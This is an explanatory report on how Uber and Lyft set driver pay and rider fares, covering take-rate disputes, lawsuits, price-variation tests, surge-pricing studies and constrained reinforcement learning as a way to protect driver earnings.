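Drivers complained that they could no longer tell what a trip would pay. To test this, Binns and colleagues trained models to predict pay from over 60 features of a trip, such as its distance and the time of day. They trained each model on trips from one year and tested it on trips from another. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022, but one trained on trips from 2022 scored −54 on trips from 2023.

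The researchers' other results fit poorly with their view that this collapse is a sign that drivers' old knowledge had lost its value. A model trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 on trips from 2023, and one trained on 2019 scored 0.83 on 2024. If pay patterns from 2019 still predict pay in 2024, the −54 may come from an unstable model or something odd in the recent data. Models trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024, so drivers could also learn the new patterns in time.

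### Three drivers in Texas and Florida

The best-known American figures come from Len Sherman, an adjunct professor at Columbia Business School. In June 2026, he published an analysis of nine years of records from three drivers, in Dallas, Miami and Tampa, who had together completed about 50,000 trips. According to Business Insider's *Uber's Take Rate Surpasses 50%, Affecting Driver Income* (2026), the drivers got the records from Uber and reached Sherman through GigU, an app that analyzes earnings.

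Uber's take rate rose in two steps. Sellers (2026), in *Your next performance management system might work like Uber*, puts it at around 15% in the early years and 35% to 40% in 2019, after Uber cut driver pay before its stock market listing. The rate dipped during the pandemic, then climbed past 50% after Uber introduced upfront pricing in 2022. The first increase was larger, and it came from Uber's decision to cut pay, before the company began calculating pay separately for each trip.

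Three drivers are too few to represent a country, and Uber objected that Sherman had drawn sweeping conclusions from "a few individual stories". But the records cover a long enough period to show a trend within one driver's trips. A change in who drives for Uber can't explain such a trend, though a change in the kind of trips that driver takes could.

Other American sources cover more trips. *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025), a drivers' union report, uses tax data on over 1.4 million trips from 2019 to 2024 and finds that Uber's average cut rose steeply from $4.69 per trip. FairFare, a research project by Dana Calacci and colleagues, pools drivers' trip data to estimate take rates. Binns and colleagues credit it with influencing a Colorado law that makes platforms show drivers the fare before they accept a trip. Like the Oxford study, FairFare depends on drivers who choose to take part.

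Weekly earnings are less informative because a fall may mean that drivers earned less per hour or that they worked fewer hours. *Unpacking Uber & Lyft’s Take Rates* (2025), by the American workers' rights group NELP, reports that average weekly earnings fell from $531 to $513 at Uber and from $370 to $318 at Lyft between 2023 and 2024.

### What counts as Uber's share

Uber says it kept an average of 21% of each fare in the third quarter of 2025, less than half of Sherman's figure. Sherman counts everything the driver doesn't receive, while Uber first subtracts insurance and payments to third parties. Uber divides American fares into driver earnings, commercial car insurance, government fees and its own service fee.

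A driver's statement reproduced in NELP's *Unpacking Uber & Lyft’s Predatory ‘Take Rates’* (2025) shows how much this matters. It gives 45% of the fares to the driver and 17% to Uber, and assigns the other 38% to neither. That one statement supports three take rates:

- 17%, if Uber's take is its stated share of the whole fare
- 27%, if the 38% comes out of the fare before the split
- 55%, if Uber's take is everything the driver didn't get

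The choice also matters for Lyft's promise that drivers will keep at least 70% of fares, which a later section covers.

In the UK, the dispute is partly about how to count discounts. Suppose a trip is priced at £20, a promotion saves the rider £4 and the driver gets £14. Binns and colleagues would say that Uber took £6, because it chose to give the discount. Uber would subtract the promotion and report £2. Uber also leaves out road tolls and airport charges, saying that neither it nor the driver keeps that money.

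Insurance is the largest item in the American dispute. The Drive's *20% of Your Uber Fare Actually Goes to Insurance Alone* reports an estimate by Gridwise, a company that analyzes gig work, that insurance accounts for more than 20% of a fare. Together with Uber's 21%, that makes over 41%, before government fees. In California, where Uber says insurance accounts for 31% of the average fare, the total is 52%. So a driver there could receive less than half of what riders pay even if Uber's figures are right.

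The best definition depends on the purpose. A driver gets the same pay whether the missing money went to an insurer or to Uber, but the distinction matters a great deal for judging Uber's profit, if the insurance charge reflects a real cost. NELP adds that Uber deducts its own operating expenses before calculating shares, but not the driver's fuel, maintenance or depreciation.

Hourly pay figures have the same problem. Uber told Sherman that its median American driver earns over $30 per "utilized hour", including tips, but that measure leaves out standby time. If American drivers were busy for 53% of their logged-in time, as the UK figures imply, $30 would come to about $16 per logged-in hour, before costs.

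### The same road, about a hundred times

Sherman also examined whether the insurance charge varies as a real cost would. One driver had made about 100 nearly identical 60-mile trips from Ithaca, New York, to Syracuse airport, in the same car and with the same type of service. Benzinga's *Uber's Insurance Charges Varied by Ride Despite the Same Route and Driver* reports 120 pre-booked rides over two years. The amount Uber listed for insurance and operating expenses ranged from $13.75 to $50.00.

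The fare and the driver's pay explained the differences in listed expenses, but the day, the time and the type of service did not. Sellers reports in *Uber’s insurance story has a $5.8 billion problem* that listed expenses were $3.00 higher when the fare was $10 above average and $4.30 higher when the driver's pay was $10 below average.

This is partly arithmetic, because when the fare rises by $10 and the driver's pay stays the same, the rest of the fare must grow by $10. If expenses were a fixed cost of driving 60 miles, the whole $10 would show up in Uber's fee. Instead, about $3 went to expenses, which Uber's definition of its take rate leaves out. On this route, Uber's definition therefore gave the lowest take rate relative to Sherman's on the trips where the gap between fare and pay was widest.

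The explanation may be innocent. Uber calls these amounts estimates, and it may spread its total insurance bill over trips partly in proportion to their fares. The charge on any one trip would then be a poor measure of what that trip cost to insure, but the national average of 21% could still be correct. Uber has not published the calculation for individual trips, so outsiders can't check this.

Insurance charges can also vary for reasons unrelated to distance. Gridwise's *The 2026 Insurance Fees Report* (2026) found that they were 37.6% higher per trip in Chicago's 20 poorest zip codes than in the rest of the area, though trips were about the same length. More accidents or claims there might explain that difference, but they would not explain a range from $13.75 to $50.00 on one road with one driver.

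### Whether Uber tailors pay to each driver

A take rate that varies by trip doesn't mean pay varies by driver. Uber could offer £14 for one trip and £11 for another, whichever driver received the offer. Individually tailored pay would mean offering different drivers different amounts for the same trip.

Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, added to suspicions that the company tailors pay to individual drivers when he spoke in an early 2024 earnings call about offering "the right trip at the right price to the right driver" and targeting trips according to drivers' preferences and behavior. He could have been describing tailored pay, or just a system that shows airport trips to drivers who like them.

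In September 2026, Worker Info Exchange International sued Uber in Amsterdam over pay set by its algorithm. The Dutch foundation, which is linked to the nonprofit that supplied the Oxford data, is acting on behalf of drivers in seven European countries, including the UK. Booth (2026), in *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*, puts the number of drivers at about 241,000. The foundation had sent Uber a formal warning in November 2025, according to ETUC's *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025).

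The foundation Worker Info Exchange International alleges that Uber's software sets pay and assigns work without the human involvement that EU data protection law requires for decisions with serious effects. It also accuses Uber of unlawfully sending drivers' data outside the EU. Its web page *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* says that Uber used drivers' past data to train an algorithm that sets pay "in a way that maximises profits". The foundation wants compensation and an end to the practice.

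Richardson (2026), in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, reports the losses estimated by Oxera, an economics consultancy that the foundation hired:

| Affected drivers in | Lost income per year | Fall in real hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| UK, since 2021 | £5,300 | £3.44 |
| Netherlands, since 2022 | €7,500 | €7.15 |

The UK hourly figure is close to the £3.14 in the Oxford study, but this is weak confirmation if both rely on records that the same organization collected. If "affected" excludes drivers whose pay rose, such as the 21 in the Oxford study, the average loss across all drivers would be smaller. The case's commercial backer could receive up to 25% of drivers' compensation if the claim succeeds.

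MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm* (2026) reports that Uber "categorically" rejects the allegations, and Booth reports that the company denies that a driver's history of accepting trips affects pay. The latter denial doesn't rule out tailoring offers to a driver's usual hours or area. It also doesn't address the complaint about training, because an algorithm could learn from thousands of drivers' past responses how little most of them will accept, then make everyone the same low offer.

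Drivers' own accounts are mostly about the number of offers rather than the pay. In Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’*, Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber in France until 2019, claims that drivers who refused too many trips received fewer offers. In the Oxford study, drivers whose hourly pay held steady or rose tended to accept a slightly larger share of offers. Uber might have rewarded them for this, but accepting more offers also shortens the wait between trips, which raises hourly pay without any special treatment.

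Settling the question would require records of all offers, including those drivers refused. Researchers could then look for cases in which Uber offered the same trip to two drivers at nearly the same moment, and check whether the one who usually accepts low pay was offered less. They can't run this test on the Ithaca trips, because those all involve one driver. The lawsuit might make the test possible if the court orders Uber to disclose how it sets pay. An Amsterdam appeal court has already treated Uber's price calculations as automated decisions that the company must explain to drivers, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights*.

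### Reading an algorithm from its results

The UK records are consistent with an algorithm trained to maximize platform revenue after driver pay. Such an algorithm would tend to charge riders more when they are willing to pay high fares, without passing the increase on to drivers. It would not account for drivers' unpaid waiting unless the waiting eventually cost the platform money.

The trip records fit simpler systems equally well. Suppose Uber paid drivers a fixed rate for time and distance, worth £12 for a certain trip, and a manager decided to charge £16 on quiet days and £24 on busy ones. The take rate would be 25% on quiet days and 50% on busy ones, so it would rise with fares, and pay would no longer follow fares, with no learning involved. The prediction-based pricing described earlier could also produce the same records as a bandit or full reinforcement learning.

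The trip records also don't contradict the company experiments in which learned dispatch raised driver income. Those experiments held the pay rules constant, while the Oxford study compared one year with the next. Better dispatch could have raised UK drivers' earnings by 0.5%, the gain Uber reports, in the same year that longer waits and new pay rules lowered them by much more.

More detailed records could reveal some kinds of learning. A bandit experiments with prices, so it would sometimes make different offers for the same trip under the same conditions, and a large set of simultaneous offers might show this. But a bandit trained to raise drivers' earnings would also have to experiment, so even clear signs of testing would not show what the bandit was trained to maximize.

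## What studies show about riders' gains and losses

Riders did better than drivers under early algorithmic pricing. In two studies, economists working with Uber's data estimated that riders in 2015 gained about $1.60 for every dollar they spent, and that surge pricing in 2017 helped riders but left drivers slightly worse off. Both studies cover an older system, in which a rule raised fares by the same multiple for everyone in an area. In 2026, Consumer Reports found that people who requested the same trip within minutes of each other often saw very different prices. It could not establish whether those prices depended on who was asking.

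### What riders would have paid

To add up riders' surplus, researchers need to know how many people would still have booked at higher fares, which sales records don't show. Cohen, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus*, found the answer in a rounding rule. When an area had too few drivers, Uber multiplied the normal fare by a number that its software calculated to many decimal places, but the app charged a rounded figure. At a calculated 1.249, riders paid 1.2 times the normal fare. At 1.251, they paid 1.3 times. Conditions on the street were practically identical, so a difference in bookings came almost entirely from the price. (Waits were also about eight seconds shorter just above the threshold, and the researchers adjusted for that.)

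The data covered almost 50 million app sessions from four American cities in the first half of 2015, including those in which someone saw the price and didn't book. Where the fare jumped from 1.2 to 1.3 times normal, an increase of 8.3%, bookings fell by about 3%. Averaged over all the jumps, a 1% higher fare cut bookings by 0.55%.

Rider surplus is calculated one fare increase at a time. Suppose 100 people book at a normal fare of $10. At 1.2 times the fare, 11 would drop out. The other 89 would have paid $12, so each gained at least $2, or $178 in total. At 1.3 times, about 85 would remain, which adds another $1 for each of them. The calculation continues to 4.9 times the normal fare and assumes that nobody would pay more than that. Riders gained $1.57 for each dollar spent at the normal fare. Scaled up to the whole country, the estimate is $6.8 billion of rider surplus in 2015 from UberX,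 the company's standard service.

Two of the five authors worked at Uber, but the method is good, and several checks for bias changed the estimated total by only about a tenth. The estimate is narrow, though. Cohen and colleagues describe it as what riders would lose if Uber unexpectedly disappeared for a day, before anyone could buy a car or a competitor could move in. It compares having UberX with not having it, so it doesn't measure what the pricing algorithm contributed.

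Riders' surplus is large because they respond little to price, at least in the short run. If a 10% higher fare loses only 5.5% of bookings, total fares rise by about 4%. A platform could therefore try to collect the billions in surplus for itself by raising fares.

### Surge pricing compared with one steady price

Castillo (2025), in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, takes up the question that the 2015 estimate leaves open. The paper models Uber's market in detail and simulates it twice, once with surge pricing and once with uniform prices, which depend only on a trip's distance and duration. For every $100 of fares, surge pricing changed each party's position as follows:

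| | Effect of surge pricing per $100 of fares |
|---|---|
| Riders | +$3.57 |
| Drivers | −$0.98 |
| Uber's current profit | −$0.50 |
| Total welfare | +$2.15 |

Riders at every income level gained. Among drivers, those who worked long hours lost the most, especially women.

Castillo's 2020 draft of *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* has somewhat different estimates but explains where they come from. The data cover central Houston in March and April 2017, when Uber had no ride-hailing competitor there. Castillo had riders' and drivers' locations every few seconds, and estimated how riders responded to fares and waits, when drivers chose to work, and where they went between trips.

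In the draft, surge pricing saved drivers about five times as much time per trip as it saved riders, but riders valued each minute far more because they were often hurrying to an appointment or a flight. When cars were scarce, surge pricing also directed them to the people willing to pay the most, rather than to whoever was near a driver, as a uniform price did. Drivers gained nothing from that, since one fare is worth about as much to them as another.

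These effects alone would have left drivers slightly better off. Drivers lost because surge pricing let Uber charge less on average, and the draft assumes that Uber did so. Castillo found that Uber's fares in Houston were at the level best for riders, well below the level that would have maximized short-run profit, and assumed that Uber would also choose the best price for riders if it had to charge a uniform one. That assumption was reasonable for a company that was losing money to win customers. Uber has since become very profitable, and a company that used surge pricing to raise its margin could keep the gain riders received in 2017.

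### The wild goose chase

The main reason flexible fares can help everyone is a breakdown that happens when fares are too low. Castillo and Weyl (2016), in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*, start from the fact that every working driver is idle, on the way to a pickup or carrying a passenger. Let *D* be the number of drivers, *I* the number who are idle, *R* the number of trips that start per minute, *T* the length of a trip and *w*(*I*) the time a pickup takes. Then

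$$D = I + w(I)\,R + T\,R \quad\Rightarrow\quad R = \frac{D - I}{T + w(I)}$$

With fewer idle drivers, the nearest one is farther away, so *w* rises. Suppose a city has 100 drivers, trips take 15 minutes and pickups take 20/√*I* minutes:

| Idle drivers | Pickup time | Driving to a pickup | Carrying a passenger | Trips per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 min | 16 | 59 | 237 |
| 16 | 5 min | 21 | 63 | 252 |
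| 4 | 10 min | 38 | 58 | 230 |
| 1 | 20 min | 57 | 42 | 170 |

Putting idle drivers to work produces more trips at first, but past a certain point it produces fewer because drivers spend their time crossing the city to reach distant riders. In the last row, more than half of the drivers are making these long pickups, and the city completes a third fewer trips than it could. Drivers earn only while carrying someone, so their hourly income also falls by a third, and some go home, which makes the shortage worse.

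When a low fare attracts more requests than drivers can handle, they end up making long drives to distant pickups. A higher fare prevents this, and riders who still travel get a car in minutes. A single all-day price would have to be high enough for the busiest hour. In an example based on Manhattan data, Castillo and Weyl put the best single price at over 97% of the peak surge price and over 47% above the price at the quietest hour. If the peak fare were $20, riders would pay about $19.40 at all times, compared with about $13.20 at the quietest hour under surge pricing.

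Platforms have other ways to prevent the problem. Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2025) find in *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing* that some changes to the matching algorithm also prevent it. Azagirre and colleagues at Lyft describe the typical remedy as waiting before assigning a driver or turning down some requests. DiDi replaced surge pricing with queues, according to Castillo's draft. With a queue, riders wait longer instead of paying more, which suits people who have more time than money.

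The argument justifies only some of today's pricing. It supports higher fares at times and places where drivers are scarce, but not different fares for two people on the same corner at the same moment, since each would take the same driver out of circulation. It also doesn't justify the platform keeping the increase, because a surge that drivers don't share in reduces requests but does little to attract more drivers. In Houston, drivers received most of a surge fare, which drew more of them to busy areas. In the UK records, Uber's take rate rises with the fare, so less of the increase reaches drivers.

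### Twenty-nine prices for one trip

The Houston system set one multiplier for everyone within a hexagon about 400 meters across and updated it every two minutes, so two neighbors with the same destination would have seen the same fare. In June 2026, the American nonprofit Consumer Reports published *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, which tested whether that was still true.

In March and April, 174 volunteers priced trips on Uber and Lyft. The main test covered 30 routes in 17 states, 15 on each app. The volunteers on each route entered the same start and destination, usually within six minutes of each other and often within the same minute, and took screenshots. In another 12 tests, in Portland, Oregon, volunteers bought rides in person.

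All 30 routes had at least two groups of prices that were 5% or more apart. The median gap between the lowest and highest groups was 42.4%. Consumer Reports originally calculated 49.8%, but revised the figure after Uber found errors in the entries of three volunteers, one of whom had priced a more expensive pre-booked service. On an 18-mile Lyft trip across Kansas City, 55 volunteers saw 29 different prices. About half would have paid roughly $40, seven less than $31, and six between about $50 and $65.

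Discounts account for much of the spread in prices on the two routes where volunteers checked them closest together in time. In Phoenix, 18 volunteers priced an Uber trip at 5:47 pm. Before discounts, their fares ranged from about $55 to $60, a gap of 9%. Thirteen of them got promotions, and the final prices ranged from $41.21 to $56.96, a gap of 38%. In Atlanta, 37 volunteers priced a Lyft trip at 8:26 pm. Their fares ranged from $12.92 to $14.99 before discounts and from $2.28 to $14.99 after. But discounts don't explain all of the differences. On a Florida route, one volunteer saw a fare of $98.95 discounted to $89.05, while another saw $65.95 with no discount.

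Nearly half of the prices came with an advertised discount. Consumer Reports judged 12.4% of these discounts to be fake, because the "reduced" price was about what riders without an offer were paying. One volunteer in Florida saw $82.08 crossed out and replaced by $65.95, and 40 others on that route saw prices between $65.93 and $65.99.

### The companies' replies

Both companies deny personalizing their base fares (fares before promotions), and Consumer Reports does not claim that they do. Uber argues in its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) that the volunteers were pricing different trips. Its fares can change within seconds, while a screenshot shows only the minute. The app also holds a fare for a while after showing it, so two screenshots from 5:47 might contain fares from different moments. Phones side by side can report slightly different locations. Both companies also say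 that a burst of requests from volunteers might itself look like a rise in demand.

Uber adds that over 80% of the original fares in the partial data it received were within 5% of the median for their route. This is compatible with the large headline gap, which is the difference between the highest and lowest fares after discounts.

Consumer Reports did not control for the supply of drivers, routing or network delays, and any of these could explain the difference between $55 and $60. They are a less convincing explanation for the difference between $65.95 and $98.95. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who has audited both companies' pricing, doubted that a few dozen people could move prices so much outside a rush-hour hot spot.

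Uber says a discount is not fake just because the discounted fare is above the route's median, which is not the "real" price of any one trip. If the median fare is $10 and a rider's own fare is $12, a $1 promotion is genuine even though the rider pays $11. That is correct, but it would be an odd coincidence if dozens of undiscounted fares landed within a few cents of the discounted one. Uber's better explanation for the Florida case is that the banner read "Fares lower than usual" and compared the current fare with past ones. If so, the volunteer paid the same as everyone else, and the harm was in the impression of a bargain.

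### Telling variation from personalization

Fares can differ between riders for any reason, but they are personalized only when the difference depends on who the riders are or how they have behaved. Lyft says that riders with the same pickup and destination at the same moment see the same upfront price. Under that policy, prices could still vary widely by route and time, but they would not be personalized.

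Researchers could use matched accounts to test whether a platform's prices depend on riders' histories. They would create pairs of accounts with the same history and request prices for the same trip from both at once. Any gap within these pairs would be noise from sources such as timing and location. They would then repeat the test with pairs whose histories differ, for example an account that always accepts the first price and one that often closes the app. If the average gap were 3% in both sets of pairs, the histories would have no visible effect. If it were 3% in the first set and 8% in the second, or if the account that always accepts consistently paid more, the platform would be using the histories or something closely related to them.

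Such a test would have to control for the factors Uber raised in its objections. The researchers would need to log each request to the second, fix the pickup point, let held fares expire, alternate which account goes first and keep the number of accounts small. They would also need to record base fares and promotions separately. A rough version might be possible with the existing data, because some volunteers priced several routes. If prices varied only by chance, a volunteer who got a high price on one route should be no more likely than the others to get one on the next.

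Uber could probably settle much of this with its own records, which should show what went into each fare. It used those records to find the errors in the Consumer Reports data, by matching the anonymized prices to individual volunteers.

Uber and Lyft both say they use personal data to target promotions, though they don't disclose all the factors. Lyft's patents describe a score for a rider's willingness to pay, and Uber's describe drawing inferences from walking speed and phone angle, but a patent doesn't show that a company uses the idea. Promotions are also becoming more common. An analysis of ride data for Consumer Reports by researchers at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, found advertised discounts on 1.9% of Lyft rides in 2023 and 21.25% in 2025. At Uber, the share rose from 8.5% to 11.67%.

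Personalized prices are not necessarily worse for riders than uniform ones. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* summarizes a study of a ride-hailing platform on which drivers bid for trips. When the researchers simulated letting the platform set a uniform price instead, its profits nearly tripled, riders' welfare fell by a third and drivers' profits fell by about 75%. Compared with that uniform price, prices tailored to riders' sensitivity to cost and waiting raised the platform's profits by about 8%, increased the number of completed rides and left drivers better off. The platform's large gain and the riders' large loss came from letting the platform set prices, even uniform ones.

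### Differences between neighborhoods

A fare can disadvantage a group without using personal data, because location can be a proxy for income and race. Consumer Reports cites a study of Chicago in which Uber and Lyft fares were higher for trips tied to lower-income and nonwhite neighborhoods. Lyft called the study "deeply flawed" for relying on neighborhood demographics. The criticism is partly valid, since a rider going to a poor neighborhood may be a visitor from a rich one, but residents presumably take many of these trips.

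The cause is harder to identify. The higher insurance charges that Gridwise found in Chicago's poorest zip codes might account for part of the difference. Uber also says it raises the upfront price when a driver will probably take longer to reach the pickup point, so trips from areas with few nearby drivers would cost more. An algorithm might also have learned that people with poor public transport accept higher fares. Residents pay more in all three cases, but only the last increase comes from their lack of alternatives rather than from the cost of providing the ride.

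Riders can also lose by waiting longer. In Castillo's Houston data, average pickup times ranged from about four minutes in some parts of the center to about six in others. Because these averages are by location, they don't establish which income or racial groups waited longer. In the simulation by Toft and colleagues, both operators moved cars from low-income to high-income areas, which suggests one reason a profit-seeking fleet might leave poorer riders waiting. Dispatch that favors trips to busier areas can add to their wait.

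### Who can be charged more

Flexible pricing can raise riders' total surplus while charging more to those with the fewest alternatives. Suppose 100 riders pay £20 each for a trip and drivers get £14. By fitting acceptance curves as described earlier, the platform learns that 70 of the riders would readily take a bus or a competitor's car and 30 would not. It cuts the fare to £18 for the first group and raises it to £24 for the second. The lower fare also attracts 20 new riders, who would have paid up to £19 on average.

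| Riders | Number | Old fare | New fare | Change in their total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With alternatives | 70 | £20 | £18 | +£140 |
| Without alternatives | 30 | £20 | £24 | −£120 |
| New | 20 | No trip | £18 | +£20 |

Riders as a whole gain £40. Most pay less, but the 30 who depend on the service pay £4 more each. The platform's margin rises from £600 to £660, and drivers get 20 more trips. Consumer Reports cites a 2017 study of another kind of company, where personalized prices could have raised profits by 55% while lowering prices for more than 60% of customers. The rest, fewer than 40%, would have paid the same or more.

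Castillo's finding that every income group gained from surge pricing doesn't rule this out. Surge pricing in 2017 could not target individual riders, and income is a poor guide to who has alternatives, since within any income group some people have a car and others can't drive. In the Houston data, poorer riders were more sensitive to price, so a platform that knew only their income might offer them lower fares.

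Gretchen Forsyth, who is 75 and legally blind, relies on Uber and Lyft for shopping and medical appointments in a suburb of Las Vegas. She told Consumer Reports that she feels "trapped" by the lack of other reliable transport. By Cohen and colleagues' method, riders like her would have some of the largest surpluses, because they would keep booking at much higher fares. There is no evidence that either company charges her more, and Uber says it does not use disability status to set fares or promotions. But even without data on her disability, a promotion system could learn that she books without a discount and stop offering her one.

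## Writing other parties' interests as constraints

One way to remedy a narrow reward is to keep it but limit how the algorithm may affect other people. For example, a platform might maximize its income on condition that drivers average at least £17 an hour, or that riders wait no more than six minutes. Standard methods can solve such problems, but they usually guarantee only that the limit is met on average, so many drivers can earn less than £17 an hour even when the platform meets the limit.

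### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process has states, actions and a reward like any other reinforcement learning problem, plus one or more further quantities with limits. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, write it as

$$\max_{\pi}\ V_r^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{c_i}^{\pi} \ge b_i \ \text{ for each limit } i$$

*V_r* is the expected total reward under policy π, *V_c* is the expected total of a protected quantity, such as driver pay, and *b* is the minimum allowed for that quantity. A maximum, such as a cap on waiting time, fits the same form if the quantity and its limit are both negated.

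The platform could instead add weighted driver pay to the reward. Someone would then have to decide how much platform income a pound of driver pay is worth, and the level of pay would depend on that weight. With a constraint, someone decides the level of pay and the algorithm works out the weight.

Rawat credits Altman's 1999 book on the subject with showing that the problem can become a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly. The trick is to search over how often each action occurs in each state, rather than over policies. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) describes a version for long-run averages, which suits limits in pounds per hour. If *x*(*s*, *a*) is the share of time that the system spends in state *s* taking action *a*, the program is

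$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c(s,a) \ge b,$$

$$\sum_{a} x(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,x(s',a') \ \text{ for each } s, \qquad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a) = 1$$

The first condition is the limit. The second, in which *P* is the probability of moving from one state to another, requires the system to enter each state as often as it leaves it. The third makes the shares add up to one. To turn the solution into a policy, the platform chooses each action in a given state with probability equal to that action's share of the time spent in the state. The best policy is often partly random, and with *K* limits it mixes at most *K* + 1 deterministic policies.

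### Two policies and a limit of £17

Suppose a platform in a small town has two policies. Policy A earns it £100 an hour and pays drivers an average of £14 an hour. Policy B earns it £80 and pays drivers £20. The limit on average driver pay is £17, so the program is

$$\max\ 100x_A + 80x_B \quad \text{subject to} \quad 14x_A + 20x_B \ge 17, \quad x_A + x_B = 1$$

The answer is to use each policy half the time, which earns £90 and pays exactly £17. Policy A alone would break the limit, and policy B alone would earn £10 less than this mix.

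If the limit rose to £18, the platform could use policy A only a third of the time, and its income would fall to £86.67. The extra £1 of hourly pay would cost it £3.33, which is the limit's shadow price. The shadow price is the same for any limit between £14 and £20. Below £14 it is zero, because policy A already meets the limit, and above £20 the problem has no solution.

### How the multiplier learns

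A real city has far too many states for an exact program. Most learning algorithms use a primal-dual method, which moves the limit into the objective with a multiplier λ:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V_r^{\pi} + \lambda\,(V_c^{\pi} - b), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

Each round of training has three steps. The algorithm improves the policy for the combined reward, *r* + λ*c*. It then measures the driver pay that results. Finally, it raises λ if pay is below the limit and lowers it if pay is above:

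$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda - \eta\,(V_c^{\pi} - b)\big)$$

The step size η controls how fast the multiplier moves. With η = 0.2 and a multiplier that starts at zero, training in the small town goes like this:

| Round | λ | Score of A (100 + 14λ) | Score of B (80 + 20λ) | Choice | Pay against the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 80 | A | £3 below |
| 2 | 0.6 | 108.4 | 92 | A | £3 below |
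| 6 | 3.0 | 142 | 140 | A | £3 below |
| 7 | 3.6 | 150.4 | 152 | B | £3 above |
| 8 | 3.0 | 142 | 140 | A | £3 below |

From round 6 onward, the multiplier jumps back and forth across the shadow price of 3.33, and the algorithm alternates between the two policies forever. Average pay approaches £17, but the algorithm never settles on the half-and-half policy.

*CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, describes the multiplier as accumulating the violation. In this example, λ is 0.2 times the total shortfall so far. If each round lasts an hour, a driver who worked the first five rounds is £15 short in total when λ reaches 3.0, and the algorithm does not make up that loss later. Drivers actually lose this money if training takes place in a live market, but not if it takes place in a simulator.

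Two methods from the late 2010s brought constraints into training with neural networks. Constrained policy optimization, by Achiam and colleagues, allows only small changes to the policy at each update and tries to choose one that satisfies every constraint. Reward-constrained policy optimization, by Tessler and colleagues, includes the constraint in the reward, weighted by a multiplier, and learns the policy and the multiplier at different speeds. According to Rawat, the dominant method in practice now combines a multiplier with PPO, a widely used training algorithm that also discourages large policy changes.

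Rawat tests a multiplier method on a simulated factory with a carbon emissions cap of 31.35 tons. The best possible policy within the cap earned 186.4. Over ten training runs, the learned policy earned an average of 178.4 and emitted an average of 28.44 tons. An algorithm with no cap earned 257.8 and emitted 99.08 tons. The learned policy's average emissions were within the cap, but the standard error of 3.60 implies that individual runs typically differed from the average by about 11 tons, so some of the ten probably exceeded the cap.

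The method can also fall short on fairness. In the simulations in *HCRide*, a multiplier-based algorithm treated passengers less evenly than the paper's own method, although both used the same fairness-based reward. *HCRide* attributes this to the multiplier-based algorithm's weaker exploration and updates.

### What the average hides

The £17 limit applies to average pay, so it doesn't determine which drivers earn £14. The platform could use policy A every other hour. If it could apply the policies to different drivers, it could instead pay half of them £14 permanently and the other half £20. Both arrangements earn £90 and meet the limit.

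The mathematical guarantee for a primal-dual method can be even weaker. Lu and colleagues point out that it typically applies to a mixture of all the policies produced during training, from which the platform picks one at random. In the small town, the platform could toss a coin once and run policy A forever if it came up heads. Expected pay before the toss would be £17.

Discounting adds a further loophole, because many constrained problems discount the protected quantity in the same way as the reward, so early hours count for more. With a discount factor of 0.9 per hour, the first seven hours carry 52% of the total weight. A platform could pay £20 an hour for the first seven hours and £14 an hour from then on, and the discounted average would still be above £17. Long-run averages avoid this problem, but they are unaffected by any bad period that eventually ends.

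A limit on an expected total also permits very bad outcomes if they are unlikely enough, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. If one driver in 100 earned nothing and the others earned £17.18 each, the average would still be just over £17.

The expected total also depends on where drivers start. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies how the solution changes with the mix of starting states. If half of drivers start in the center and can expect £20, and the rest start in the suburbs and can expect £14, the limit holds only on average across the fleet. It fails if more drivers start in the suburbs than the designers assumed.

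*Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) studies a platform that controls many drivers at once and aims for fairness between them. It proves that if all drivers have the same prospects and the policy ignores their identities, maximizing platform reward plus average driver reward is enough to give the best fair outcome. The platform decides how many drivers should take each action, then draws lots to decide which ones.

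Drawing lots equalizes drivers' expected pay, but not what they actually earn. If each driver in the small town had an even chance of a £14 day or a £20 day, about 3% would get five £14 days in a five-day week. Over a year, most would average close to £17 a day. But real drivers differ in where they live, when they can work and which areas they know, so treating them equally no longer gives them equal expected pay. For such cases, Tu and colleagues train a policy directly on a fairness objective.

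### Stricter limits and what they cost

The obvious repair is to apply the limit to something narrower than the overall average. In the small town, the choices are as follows:

| Limit | Platform income per hour | Outcome for drivers |
|---|---|---|
| None | £100 | £14 in every hour |
| £17 on average, across all drivers and hours | £90 | Half the drivers may stay at £14 |
| £17 for each driver over a long period | £90 | Everyone averages £17, but half their hours pay £14 |
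| Average shortfall below £17 of at most 50p | £83.33 | One hour in six pays £14 |
| £17 in every hour | £80 | £20 in every hour |

Here the platform does no worse with a limit for each driver than with one limit for all of them, because the drivers are interchangeable and it can rotate them. In a real fleet, rotation might mean sending drivers to areas they don't know or offering work at times when they can't drive. Learning to meet a separate limit for each of thousands of drivers is also much harder than learning to meet a single shared one.

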